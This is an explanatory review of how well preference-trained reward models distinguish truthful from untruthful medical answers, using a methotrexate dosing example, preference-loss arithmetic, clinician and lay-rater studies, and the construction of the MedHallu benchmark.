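# How well preference-trained reward models separate truthful from untruthful medical answers

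## Reward models and truthful answers in medicine

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers use these scores to choose between a language model's answers and to train language models to write higher-scoring ones. Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question and a label showing which one someone preferred. People can prefer an answer without having checked it, so the scores may not be higher for answers that are medically true.

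A patient with rheumatoid arthritis has just been prescribed methotrexate tablets for the first time and asks how often to take them. One answer is to take them once a week, on the same day each week. It adds that the doctor will check blood count, liver and kidneys during treatment, and that mouth ulcers, a sore throat or bruising are reasons to seek medical advice immediately. Another answer is almost identical in wording, except that it says to take the tablets once a day, at the same time each day.

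Both answers read well and match in length, layout and tone, but one says to take methotrexate weekly and the other says daily. Medsafe's *Spotlight on oral weekly methotrexate* (2025), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, warns that mistaken daily use can cause fatal toxicity. The British regulator's notice *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020) cites 11 UK reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between January 2006 and July 2020. A reward model that tracks medical truth should score the weekly answer higher, while one that tracks only how well an answer reads should score the two about the same.

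### What goes in and what comes out

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into one number, r(x, y), where x is the question and y is the answer. The input doesn't include a drug reference, so a lower score for the daily answer has to come from what the language model learned earlier or from the preference pairs. The standard training formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The useful comparison is therefore between the weekly answer's score and the daily one's; a score of 4.1 on its own doesn't mean that an answer is probably true.

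One use of the score is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores each, and the system shows the user the highest scorer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardBench 2* that this does not change the language model's parameters. However, if seven of eight candidates give the weekly schedule and one gives the dangerous daily schedule, an inflated score for that one answer is enough for the system to show it to the patient.

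Developers also use reward models to train language models. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with above-average scores more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy. A scoring mistake does more harm here than in selection. If the reward model keeps scoring daily-dosing answers above weekly ones, the policy will produce more daily-dosing answers, including for patients whose questions never appeared in training. Some developers combine selection and training by having the reward model rank a batch of answers and then training a language model on the best ones, a procedure called rejection sampling.

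### What counts as a truthful answer

A truthful answer asserts nothing false by the best available medical evidence, though it may leave things out or decline to answer. An untruthful answer asserts at least one medical falsehood, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. This definition follows the narrow sense of truthfulness that Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed for AI systems in general in *Truthful AI*, which requires every statement a system makes to be true. They concede that a system that states nothing meets this condition trivially, so a developer also has to aim for usefulness.

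Their condition applies to single statements, but a medical answer contains many. If one false claim makes a whole answer untruthful, longer answers are more likely to be labelled untruthful. As a hypothetical example, if each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has only about a 67% chance of containing no false ones (0.98 to the power of 20).

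Several ideas are easily confused with truthfulness, and honesty causes the most trouble. Honesty is saying what one believes. Evans and colleagues define it as they do truthfulness, but with belief in place of truth: if the system states S, then it believes S. Suppose a language model has learned from its training text that arthritis patients take methotrexate every day, and it tells a patient so. The answer is false, but it is honest to whatever extent such a model has beliefs. A reward model that receives only the question and the answer can't check honesty directly, because it has no access to the belief.

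Medical papers use the word "honesty" loosely. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) calls a component meant to ensure medical accuracy an "Honesty Reward". *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual test of medical language models, uses honesty to mean holding back when unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) turns that idea into a scoring rule for multiple-choice medical questions, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus λ for a wrong answer. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Declining to answer thus scores above a wrong answer and below a correct one, but a plain truthful/untruthful label can't show that it ranks below a correct answer.

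Faithfulness means agreement with a supplied source. If the pharmacy mistakenly printed "one dose daily" on the arthritis patient's methotrexate and the patient asked a language model to summarise the label, a summary that repeated the daily schedule would be faithful but untruthful. Changing the schedule to weekly without saying so would correct the error but make the summary unfaithful. Such a mistake is plausible, since the British notice traces overdoses to errors at every stage of treatment, including dispensing. Ghosh and colleagues use "hallucination" both for factually wrong output and for output with no basis in the input, which conflates truthfulness with faithfulness.

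Truthfulness is distinct from both helpfulness and completeness. "Your pharmacist can tell you how often to take it" is true but gives the patient very little help. The incorrect answer, to take the drug daily, looks helpful to anyone who doesn't know the drug because it is direct, clear and easy to act on. "Once a week" is true but incomplete, since it omits the blood tests and the warning signs. Adding those to an answer with the wrong dosing schedule makes it more complete, but it is still false.

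Clinical safety depends on what happens to the patient, which a truthfulness label doesn't measure. It is true that doctors prescribe weekly methotrexate for severe psoriasis, but telling a pregnant woman only that is unsafe, because Medsafe lists pregnancy as a reason not to take the drug. Some false answers are harmless. PSQH's *Call to Action*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, dates the approval of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis to 1988, and an answer that says 1978 will injure nobody. Under a true-or-false label, that error counts the same as telling a patient to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly, so anyone who cares about harm has to record severity separately.

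### Why medicine is a hard case

Official advice on medicines can change, making a true answer false. In 2020, advice on dividing the weekly dose was being removed from the UK product information for methotrexate because it had confused people and could lead to errors. An answer telling patients that the current leaflet explains how to split the dose could have been true one year and false the next. In the United States, the Sentinel Initiative, a drug-safety monitoring programme, records that the Food and Drug Administration revised its methotrexate labelling in 2019 to add a section on the risk of improper dosing. Preference pairs don't update automatically after such revisions, so a reward model trained on earlier labels may still reward the older advice.

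The evidence can also be limited. According to the same Sentinel page, nobody knew how often patients took low-dose methotrexate at the wrong frequency, but a review of patient charts at one health system, Kaiser Permanente Northern California, found a rate of 0.4%. An answer can truthfully report 0.4% as that system's finding, but not as the rate for all patients, which nobody has measured.

Whether a medical answer is true can depend on the patient. "Take methotrexate once a day" is false advice for someone with rheumatoid arthritis, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) notes that cancer treatment can involve daily doses. The truth label therefore belongs to the question and answer together, and the question sometimes leaves out relevant facts about the patient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) states that a correct medication decision may depend on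 first checking kidney function, allergies or other medicines. If a patient never mentions failing kidneys, a confident recommendation may be wrong for them even if it is right for most people who ask the same question.

Doctors find all of this difficult, and many of the people who label preference pairs aren't doctors. A lay rater comparing the two methotrexate answers has no obvious reason to suspect the daily one. If anything, everyday experience makes it seem more plausible, because relatively few medicines are taken weekly, as PSQH notes. Evans and colleagues point out that evaluators who can't verify a claim must either penalise it or assume it is correct. Penalising it discards true and useful information, and assuming it is correct lets fluent falsehoods through. Hiring specialists helps but is expensive. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which describes the training of a Chinese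 medical model, lists the cost of expert labels as one of its main obstacles.

### Labelling answers when experts disagree

Some disagreements disappear once the question is specific enough. PSQH describes low-dose methotrexate as a drug that most non-cancer patients take "just once or twice weekly", while the British and New Zealand regulators tell arthritis patients to take it once a week. Two careful raters using different sources could give opposite labels to the answer "once or twice a week". For a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, the regulators' wording is the better standard because it names the disease. A usable truth label must specify at least the condition, date and country it applies to.

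Other disagreements are real. Where evaluators can put a probability on a claim, Evans and colleagues propose comparing it with the confidence the answer expresses. Where they can't, a plausible rule is to fault answers that present a disputed matter as settled and pass those that are suitably tentative. So if specialists differ over which of two drugs to try first, "the evidence favours drug A, though some specialists start with drug B" can pass, and "drug A is the correct first choice" fails. But a writer who hedges everything would never fail under this rule. Evans and colleagues expect users to find constant caveats irritating and to push developers away from them. That seems optimistic for medicine, where readers are used to caveats and may even take them as a sign of care. Evans and colleagues also want many verdicts to stay provisional and be re-evaluated regularly, which suits medicine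 because its guidance changes.

Dataset builders mostly settle for simpler rules. One is to have two people judge each item and measure how often they agree. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, had two medical experts answer the same sample of questions from their safety test and report average agreement of 0.88. But the questions were multiple-choice, and picking the same letter is easier than agreeing on every claim in a page of free text. Ghosh and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement of 0.82 between two doctors, but the doctors were rating how well each item tested its intended quality, not whether an answer was true.

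A stricter rule is to drop any label the judges dispute. For the factual part of their general, non-medical test, Malik and colleagues kept an answer's label only if two language models independently agreed on it. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes the hardest cases. *Quark Medical Alignment* keeps such cases. Its experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs, so the developers recorded these as ties and trained the reward model to give the two answers similar scores. A tie doesn't show whether either answer is true, since both may be right or both wrong to about the same degree.

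### Scalar models, judges and process models

The model described so far, which turns a question and an answer into one number, is called a scalar reward model, or a "discriminative" one in *RRC* (2026) and some other papers. Its output includes no explanation, so if the daily answer scores 2.3 and the weekly answer 2.1, a reader can't tell from the output whether the dosing schedule affected the scores.

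A general-purpose language model can instead be prompted to judge answers. It receives written instructions, the question and usually both answers, and it writes out a comparison before naming a winner. It needs no extra training on preference pairs to do this, and the instructions can tell it what to look for. They often include several criteria. A well-known prompt that Lambert reproduces lists accuracy as one of six, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail.

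Papers also differ on whether prompted judges count as "generative" reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) includes them, using the term for any model whose score comes from text it writes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, reserve the term for models specially trained to write evaluations and list prompted judges separately. Their distinction is more useful for studying what preference labels teach, because prompted judges have had no such training. They also warn against taking the written reasons at face value, because a model that has learned only to name the preferred answer can pick it by length or style and then write criteria to match.

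Process reward models score each step of the reasoning that leads to an answer. For example, a chain of reasoning might state that rheumatoid arthritis is an autoimmune disease, that doctors treat it with low-dose methotrexate, and that patients take low-dose methotrexate every day. A process model should score the first two steps high and the last one low, which locates the error. *MAPLE* (2026), a training method that relies on such a model, justifies the design by noting that a single wrong step may invalidate a medical conclusion. This approach requires a label for every step. Scoring steps also still requires medical knowledge, and *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reliable checking in medicine has to draw on authoritative clinical evidence.

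An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled correct or incorrect and estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Some papers also use the name for scalar models trained on pairs in which the preferred answer is the correct one. Lambert points out that these are still ordinary preference-trained reward models, with the same formula and a single number as output, and that only the reason for preferring one answer over the other is different.

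## What preference labels teach a reward model

Suppose a rater compares the weekly and daily methotrexate answers and picks the weekly one. The developer stores the question, both answers and the choice, but usually not the rater's reason. Training then adjusts the reward model until its scores fit this choice and many others as closely as possible. Anything the model learns about medical truth from these labels has to come from which answers raters picked.

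### From a choice to a training loss

The reward model scores the two answers separately. Say it gives the weekly answer 1.2 and the daily answer 0.4. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for ranking things from paired comparisons, and most reward models use it to turn the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

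r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The difference of 0.8 in the example gives 0.69, so the reward model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will prefer the weekly answer over the daily one.

The training loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The rater picked the weekly answer, so the loss is −ln(0.69), or 0.37. If the rater had picked the daily answer, the loss would have been −ln(0.31), or 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, which for this pair means raising the weekly answer's score and lowering the daily answer's.

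The strength of that push is 1 minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, or 0.31 here. If the weekly answer already led by 4 points, the predicted probability would be 0.98 and the push only 0.02, so pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly have little influence. But if a careless rater picked the daily answer despite that lead, the loss would be about 4 and the push would be 0.98 in the wrong direction. Mistaken labels therefore influence a reward model most when it already has the right ranking.

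Raters also disagree with each other. If 70 out of 100 pick the weekly answer, the average loss is lowest when the reward model predicts 70%, which requires a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they split evenly, the best difference is zero. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two scores estimates how often raters prefer one answer to the other, and it reflects truthfulness only to the extent that raters prefer truthful answers.

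### No score means "true"

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss. With scores of 11.2 and 10.4, the difference is still 0.8, the probability 0.69 and the loss 0.37. The constant can also vary from question to question, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question. A developer could add 10 to every answer's score on methotrexate questions and subtract 5 from every answer's score on ibuprofen questions without changing the loss on any pair.

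So the false daily answer could score 10.4 and a true answer about ibuprofen −3 without raising the training loss. In practice, the same parameters score every question, which probably keeps the scores from drifting that far apart. But the loss doesn't prevent this, and a developer can't use the scores alone to set a cut-off between true and false answers.

A related problem arises when both answers are false. Suppose one answer tells the arthritis patient to take methotrexate once a day and the other says twice a day. A sensible rater picks once a day because it is less dangerous. The stored label is identical to one from a pair that includes a true answer, so the loss has the same form, and training raises the score of an answer that could kill the patient.

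Some platforms let raters reject both answers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians enter their own medical questions and compare answers from two randomly chosen language models. The clinicians can prefer either answer, call a tie or choose "neither". A "neither" vote could mean that both answers are false or that both are useless. The standard Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner, so a developer training a reward model on these votes would have to drop the "neither" pairs or find a separate use for them.

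### How often clinicians prefer the more accurate answer

What a reward model learns about truth from preference labels depends on how often raters pick the more truthful answer. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested this on data from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians compare language models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The full dataset has 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians, covering 13 language models and 76 medical specialties.

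Clinicians on MOOVE also rate answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. Accuracy means factual correctness and agreement with up-to-date guidelines, and a negative rating marks a problem serious enough to mislead someone. Just under a fifth of the comparisons (5,168) had all the data Elhassan and colleagues needed for their analysis, including ratings of both answers by the clinician who chose between them. The researchers could use these to check whether clinicians preferred the answer they had rated more accurate.

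In 2.1% of pairs, the clinician had rated the preferred answer less accurate than the other one. In 39.0%, the clinician had rated it no more accurate, a figure that includes the 2.1%. It follows that the preferred answer was more accurate in 61.0% of pairs and equally accurate in 36.9%. Where the two accuracy ratings differed, preference agreed with them in 61.0 out of every 63.1 pairs, or about 97%. The same arithmetic works for the other three criteria:

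| Criterion | Pairs | Preferred answer rated higher | Both rated equal | Preferred answer rated lower | Agreement where ratings differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |

Elhassan and colleagues, however, conclude that clinician preference is a poor proxy for safety, partly because between 39% and 46% of choices carry no positive safety signal on a given criterion. Nearly all of those choices are between answers that the clinician rated as equal. It seems harsh to count them against preference, since the clinician rated neither answer as better. The 97% is a good result, and it is more relevant to whether labels favour truthful answers over untruthful ones.

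Clinicians also picked a winner in roughly 1,900 pairs whose answers they had rated equally accurate, so they must have based those choices on something other than rated accuracy. A reward model trained only on the choices could not distinguish these pairs from the roughly 3,150 in which the more accurate answer won.

The 97% also needs some discounting, because two answers can differ in rated accuracy without either being untruthful. A pair rated +2 and +1 may contain two truthful answers, one of which departs slightly from a guideline, while a pair rated +2 and −2 almost certainly contains a bad falsehood. The published shares combine both kinds of pair, so they give no separate agreement rate for pairs with a bad falsehood, which matter most.

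The bigger worry is that one person made both judgements. The ratings may therefore show a halo effect, in which a good general impression of something raises the ratings of its particular qualities. Suppose a clinician can't tell which of two answers about a rare drug interaction is more accurate, but finds the first one clearer. The clinician prefers the first answer and, because of that good impression, gives it +2 for accuracy and the other +1. That pair then counts as agreement between preference and accuracy, even though accuracy had nothing to do with the choice.

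The high agreement on all four criteria could come from a halo effect or from bad answers being bad in every respect. Elhassan and colleagues found that answers with negative accuracy ratings scored lower on the other criteria too, which fits both explanations. They also found that clinicians agreed with each other less about accuracy than about most broader qualities, such as fairness or confidence. If one clinician had chosen the answer and another had rated its accuracy, the agreement would almost certainly have been below 97%, but we can't tell from the study how far below.

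### Accuracy and presentation

Elhassan and colleagues also asked which features best predict the clinicians' choices. They used the same logistic formula, but replaced differences in reward scores with differences in ratings or text features. Guessing 50% for every pair gives an average loss of 0.69. For each group of features, they calculated McFadden's pseudo-R², the fraction of this loss that the features removed.

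Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness reduced the loss by 55.1%, to about 0.31. Length, clarity and completeness, which the paper groups as surface features, reduced it by 58.8%, to about 0.29. All the features together reduced it by 73.1%. Elhassan and colleagues take the larger reduction from surface features as evidence that presentation outweighs safety in clinicians' choices. Surface features also reduced the loss more in each specialty they list, by a small margin in internal medicine and a large one in urology.

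The two figures are close enough to treat as equal, particularly as the paper gives no margin of error for either. Much of what predicts the clinicians' choices is also common to both groups of features. If the groups were independent, adding one to the other should have removed far more than 73.1% of the loss. This overlap would be expected if accurate answers also tend to be clear and complete, or if a halo effect raised all the ratings together.

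Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable. A methotrexate answer that mentions blood tests and warning signs is more complete than one that doesn't, and a clinician who prefers it for that reason is making a medical judgement. Length is the only one of the three surface features that a computer can measure without medical judgement. Preferred answers on MOOVE tended to be longer, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the 58.8% would be explained by length alone.

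In the paper, refusing to answer and telling the patient to seek care had almost no effect, together removing 0.02% of the loss. This doesn't rule out a bias among clinicians against cautious answers. In the breakdown by case length, fewer than 2% of answers were refusals, and something so rare can't explain many choices, even if clinicians strongly dislike it.

Clinicians on MedArena explained 153 of their 1,571 preferences in their own words. About a third of those explanations cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy and clinical validity. The exact shares deserve little weight, because clinicians chose whether to comment and a language model sorted their comments into categories. Clinicians who didn't mention accuracy may still care about it, since someone who thinks both answers are correct will explain their preference by some other difference.

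MedArena's preferred answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. When Wu and colleagues put length, headings, lists, bold text and citations into one model of the preferences, bold text and lists had detectable effects, but length did not. They also found that adjusting for style barely changed the ranking of the language models. This is reassuring for a leaderboard, which averages over many questions, but less so for a reward model, because it learns from individual pairs, including some where a bulleted list decided the preference.

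### Why rankings of language models add little

*Preferred, Not Safer* also supports its case against preference by comparing whole language models. The Bradley–Terry formula can also be used for this, with a score for each model instead of each answer. Some models that clinicians often preferred also had high rates of negative ratings, while others did badly on preference but well on safety. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that a preference ranking shouldn't be used as a safety ranking.

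The paper acknowledges that the models faced different cases. GPT-4o came last in the preference ranking, and 35.4% of its accuracy ratings were negative. Llama 3.3 came just above it and had no negative accuracy ratings. But clinicians tested GPT-4o on images of electrocardiograms (ECGs) and didn't test Llama 3.3 on any images. Across all the models tested on ECGs, 86.9% of answers about them failed on accuracy, compared with 2.9% of answers about reproductive health.

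Suppose two equally capable models both fail at exactly those rates. One answers only reproductive health questions and fails 2.9% of the time. The other answers 30% ECG questions and 70% reproductive health questions and fails about 28% of the time. Their preference scores could still be the same, because each comparison is between two answers to the same case, and a hard case makes both answers more likely to fail. Preference ranks may therefore not match failure rates even if clinicians always pick the more accurate answer.

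A chart in the paper shows a correlation of −0.61 between the models' preference standing and their failure rates on harmlessness, but recalculating it from the scores and failure rates the paper lists for twelve models gives about −0.06, which is practically no relationship. Either figure would be weak evidence about preference labels because the cases differ. The paired ratings are much better evidence because the question and the clinician stay the same in each comparison.

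### What lay people trust

Many preference labels come from people without medical training, for whom there's no equivalent of the MOOVE data. The closest evidence is a study of trust by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which recruited 300 online participants, 100 for each of three experiments, and kept 294 after screening. *NEJM AI* published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

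The researchers took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3, an early large language model, answer each one. Four doctors then judged whether everything in each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on their combined verdicts, 56% of the answers counted as high accuracy and 44% as low. The experiments used 30 answers from each group, along with 30 that doctors had written on HealthTap.

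In the experiment closest to preference labelling, 96 participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.26 for the high-accuracy answers and 4.06 for the low-accuracy ones, and completeness ratings were 4.03 and 3.77. None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.12, 0.16 and 0.18). When asked to imagine that their own doctor had given the answer, participants were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice (3.85) as the high-accuracy advice (4.00).

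All the averages lean towards the more accurate answers, and a larger study might well have confirmed a small difference, but the data make a large one implausible. Suppose a lay rater labels pairs using only these validity judgements, picking the answer that seems valid and flipping a coin when both or neither do. If the judgements are independent, only the high-accuracy answer seems valid in about 12% of pairs, and only the low-accuracy answer in about 4%. The rater would flip a coin for the other 83% or so, and would pick the more accurate answer about 54% of the time overall. A reward model that fitted such labels perfectly would score the two answers only 0.16 points apart.

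That 54% is a rough extrapolation, because participants rated answers one at a time. Seeing "once a week" next to "once a day" would alert a rater that one of them must be wrong, and some raters might look it up, but they couldn't tell from the conflict alone which answer to believe. We can't tell from the study how much side-by-side comparison would help.

Presentation doesn't seem to explain the result. The high-accuracy answers averaged 44 words and the low-accuracy answers 40, and the two groups did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or reading difficulty. All the answers were short and plain, and they came from an old model. A current model may give false answers less often, but those answers are likely to be longer and more polished, which would give lay readers more reason to trust them.

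Some answers in the low-accuracy group may have contained no falsehood. Three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" were enough to put an answer there, and "maybe" could mean only that the advice was debatable or depended on the patient. The four doctors also knew they were judging a language model's answers. In a follow-up, doctors who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while doctors who didn't know saw no significant difference. If prejudice put some good answers in the low-accuracy group, lay people had less of a real difference to detect.

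The third experiment revealed another source of noise. Participants saw answers randomly labeled as coming from a doctor, AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. High-accuracy GPT-3 answers earned an average trust rating of 4.55 under the doctor label and 4.10 under the AI label, although the text was the same. A reward model receives only the text, so it could not account for such a difference.

The 97% for clinicians is how often their choices matched their own ratings, while the 54% for lay people is how often their choices matched the verdicts of four doctors. The gap surely reflects both medical training and this difference in what the choices were compared against.

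### What ties do to training

Even qualified raters often find two answers equally accurate. The experts in *Quark Medical Alignment* were judging correctness itself, so they could call a tie, and they did for up to half of all pairs. That is somewhat above the 36.9% rate of equal accuracy ratings on MOOVE.

Developers usually discard pairs whose answers the experts rate as equally correct. This wastes up to half of the experts' expensive time and removes the examples that would teach the reward model when to score two answers similarly. Suppose two answers both give the weekly schedule, one in a brisk tone and one in a hesitant tone. If the developer discards that pair, nothing in the correctness labels discourages the reward model from scoring the brisk answer 3 points higher.

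A developer can instead count a tie as half a win for each answer. The loss is then lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 0.77 when they are 0.8 apart and to 1.55 when they are 3 apart, so training pulls the scores together. Quark's tie loss is meant to do the same, but the printed formula would push tied scores apart and is presumably a misprint.

The third possibility is to make raters choose even when two answers are equally correct, as ordinary preference labelling often does. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, 50 differ in correctness and 50 are tied. In the pairs that differ, raters pick the more correct answer 97% of the time, and that answer is the longer one in half of them. In the tied pairs, raters always pick the longer answer. A reward model that scored answers purely by length would match the raters' choices in all 50 tied pairs and about 25 of the others,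 or about 75 in total. One that scored purely by correctness would match 48 or 49 of the choices in the pairs that differ and, by chance, about 25 in the tied pairs, or about 74 in total.

A reward model that judged answers by correctness and used length only to break ties would match 98 or 99 of the labels, so training should favour it over a model that used either one alone. But a model can learn to do this only if it already has the medical knowledge to identify the correct answer. Otherwise, the best it can do is judge by length, which will match three-quarters of the preference labels but separate true answers from false ones no better than chance.

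## Measuring truthfulness on sets of generated answers

A reward model that judges by length can do well on preference labels without being able to recognise true answers. Testing whether it can requires labels that record which answers are true rather than which ones people prefer. Researchers choose medical questions, collect several answers to each, and have someone who can check the facts label every answer truthful or untruthful. They then score each answer with the reward model and count how often the truthful answers score higher than the untruthful ones.

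A researcher might ask four language models how often to take methotrexate tablets. A pharmacist finds that two of the answers are right and two contain a falsehood. If the two right answers are also the longest, a reward model that simply favours length will separate them perfectly. So before scoring the answers, the researcher has to check that the truthful and untruthful ones are alike in length, layout and tone, or at least that the differences don't all favour the same side.

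### How MedHallu pairs true and false answers

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 10,000 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The questions and true answers come from PubMedQA, an older collection based on the abstracts of biomedical papers. Experts had annotated 1,000 of these questions, and the other 9,000 come from a much larger part of PubMedQA with machine-made labels. The true answers give the findings of individual studies, which are a weaker standard than the best available evidence because a single study can be wrong or out of date.

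A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the false answers. It received the question, the true answer, the relevant text from the abstract, and instructions to write a plausible wrong answer similar to the true one. It could choose from four kinds of error: misreading the question, leaving out essential information, giving the wrong biological mechanism, or inventing evidence. Answers that misread the question make up 76% of the finished set, and those that invent evidence make up only 0.5%.

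Three language models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) then filtered the false answers. Each was given the true and false answers side by side, without the abstract, and picked the one that seemed more accurate. A false answer passed if at least one of them picked it and if it differed enough in meaning from the true answer. A separate model checked the difference in meaning by estimating whether each answer implied the other. When an answer failed, the generator used feedback to produce another. If every attempt failed, the researchers kept the one most similar to the true answer and classed it as easy.

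The filter's votes also set the difficulty level. A false answer is easy if it fooled one of the three models, medium if it fooled two, and hard if it fooled all three. The three filter models therefore got every hard pair wrong. A reward model built on one of them could easily score below 50% on the hard pairs for that reason alone, so such a score wouldn't show that it prefers falsehoods in general.

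Pandit and colleagues state that each false answer is within 10% of the length of the true one. However, all three example pairs that they print break this limit. The false answers have 29, 21 and 14 words, and the true answers 65, 39 and 54. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would get all three right. Three examples can't show how common the problem is, but anyone who uses the dataset should measure the lengths first. (One of the three questions is about cell death in the leaves of the lace plant, which is hardly medicine.)

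Answer length can affect these measurements a good deal. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ways of detecting false answers to general, non-medical questions. On answers from one language model, Llama, length alone scored 0.67 on average, while four of the five detection methods scored between 0.75 and 0.78. With any new test set, a sensible precaution is to score the answers by word count alone and publish the accuracy alongside that of the reward models.

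Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, also found that MedHallu's true answers depend on the original study more often than its false answers do. They classed 510 of the 1,000 expert-annotated examples as making sense only to someone who can see the study. The lace plant answer, for instance, begins "This is the first report" and later mentions "our findings". More than 85% of the false answers make sense without the study. Farrow and colleagues tested rubric scores on only the other 490 examples.

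This difference could raise or lower a reward model's accuracy. The model might give higher scores to answers that refer to a study, or lower scores to answers that mention "our findings" when the user never mentioned a paper. Another difference is that scientists wrote the true answers and a language model wrote the false ones. A reward model that favours the style of language models will score the false answers higher, whatever they claim. A set in which the same language models wrote both kinds of answer avoids this problem and is closer to how developers use reward models.

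### How well language models spotted the false answers

Pandit and colleagues used MedHallu to test prompted language models rather than reward models. Each model received a question with one answer and had to output 1 if the answer was false and 0 if it was factual. In a second version of the test, the prompt also included the relevant text from the abstract.

The results are F1 scores, each the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of false answers that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged answers that were false. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is low if either of them is low.

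| Detector | F1 without abstract | F1 with abstract | Hard items, without | Hard items, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| Nine other general models (average) | 0.533 | 0.784 | 0.412 | 0.716 |
| Four medical models (average) | 0.522 | 0.660 | 0.449 | 0.620 |

If half of the answers are false, a detector that flags every answer as false has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Without the abstract, the average general model had a lower F1 than that, but a model that flags too few answers can score below 0.67 and still tell true from false better than chance. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had an F1 of 0.522 and a precision of 0.791, so most of its flags were correct, but it flagged only about 39% of the false answers. Flagging too few answers makes no difference in a test that only compares the scores of two answers, so F1 can't be converted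 into a reward model's accuracy.

The abstract helped a lot, except with OpenBioLLM, a medical model whose F1 fell from 0.484 to 0.424. It also made the task easier, because the detector only had to check whether an answer agreed with the abstract. A reward model normally gets just the question and the answer, so the results without the abstract are the closer comparison. The gain suggests that most of these models could compare an answer with a fact but often lacked the fact. The models are fairly old now, and current ones would probably do better.

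In another version, the detectors could reply "not sure". GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the items. A scalar reward model can't do this, because it scores every answer, even on subjects it has learned nothing about.

### Natural and planted errors

MedHallu's false answers were deliberately made false. Planting errors lets researchers control how a false answer differs from a true one. If two methotrexate answers differ only in saying "once a week" or "once a day", any difference in score must come from that phrase.

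MedHallu has a model write a whole new answer, which loses most of this control. Farrow and colleagues instead started with answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had a second language model insert a single error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and leave the rest unchanged. Software checked that the edit stayed within set limits, and another language model checked that the error was there and could plausibly affect treatment. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, then looked at 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each.

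In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The share was 100% for wrong doses and thresholds, but only 50% for invented evidence. One disputed answer cited a made-up registry study to support a correct figure, which makes the answer untruthful even if nobody's treatment changes.

Natural errors, which language models make while trying to answer correctly, can look quite different from deliberately generated ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorted 59 confirmed errors in answers about European heart guidelines. Wrong numeric thresholds made up 42.4% of them, changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation 23.7%, and invented attributions 10.2%. A reward model trained on MedHallu-like data could learn to detect answers that misread the question and still fail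 to detect a wrong blood pressure threshold for treatment.

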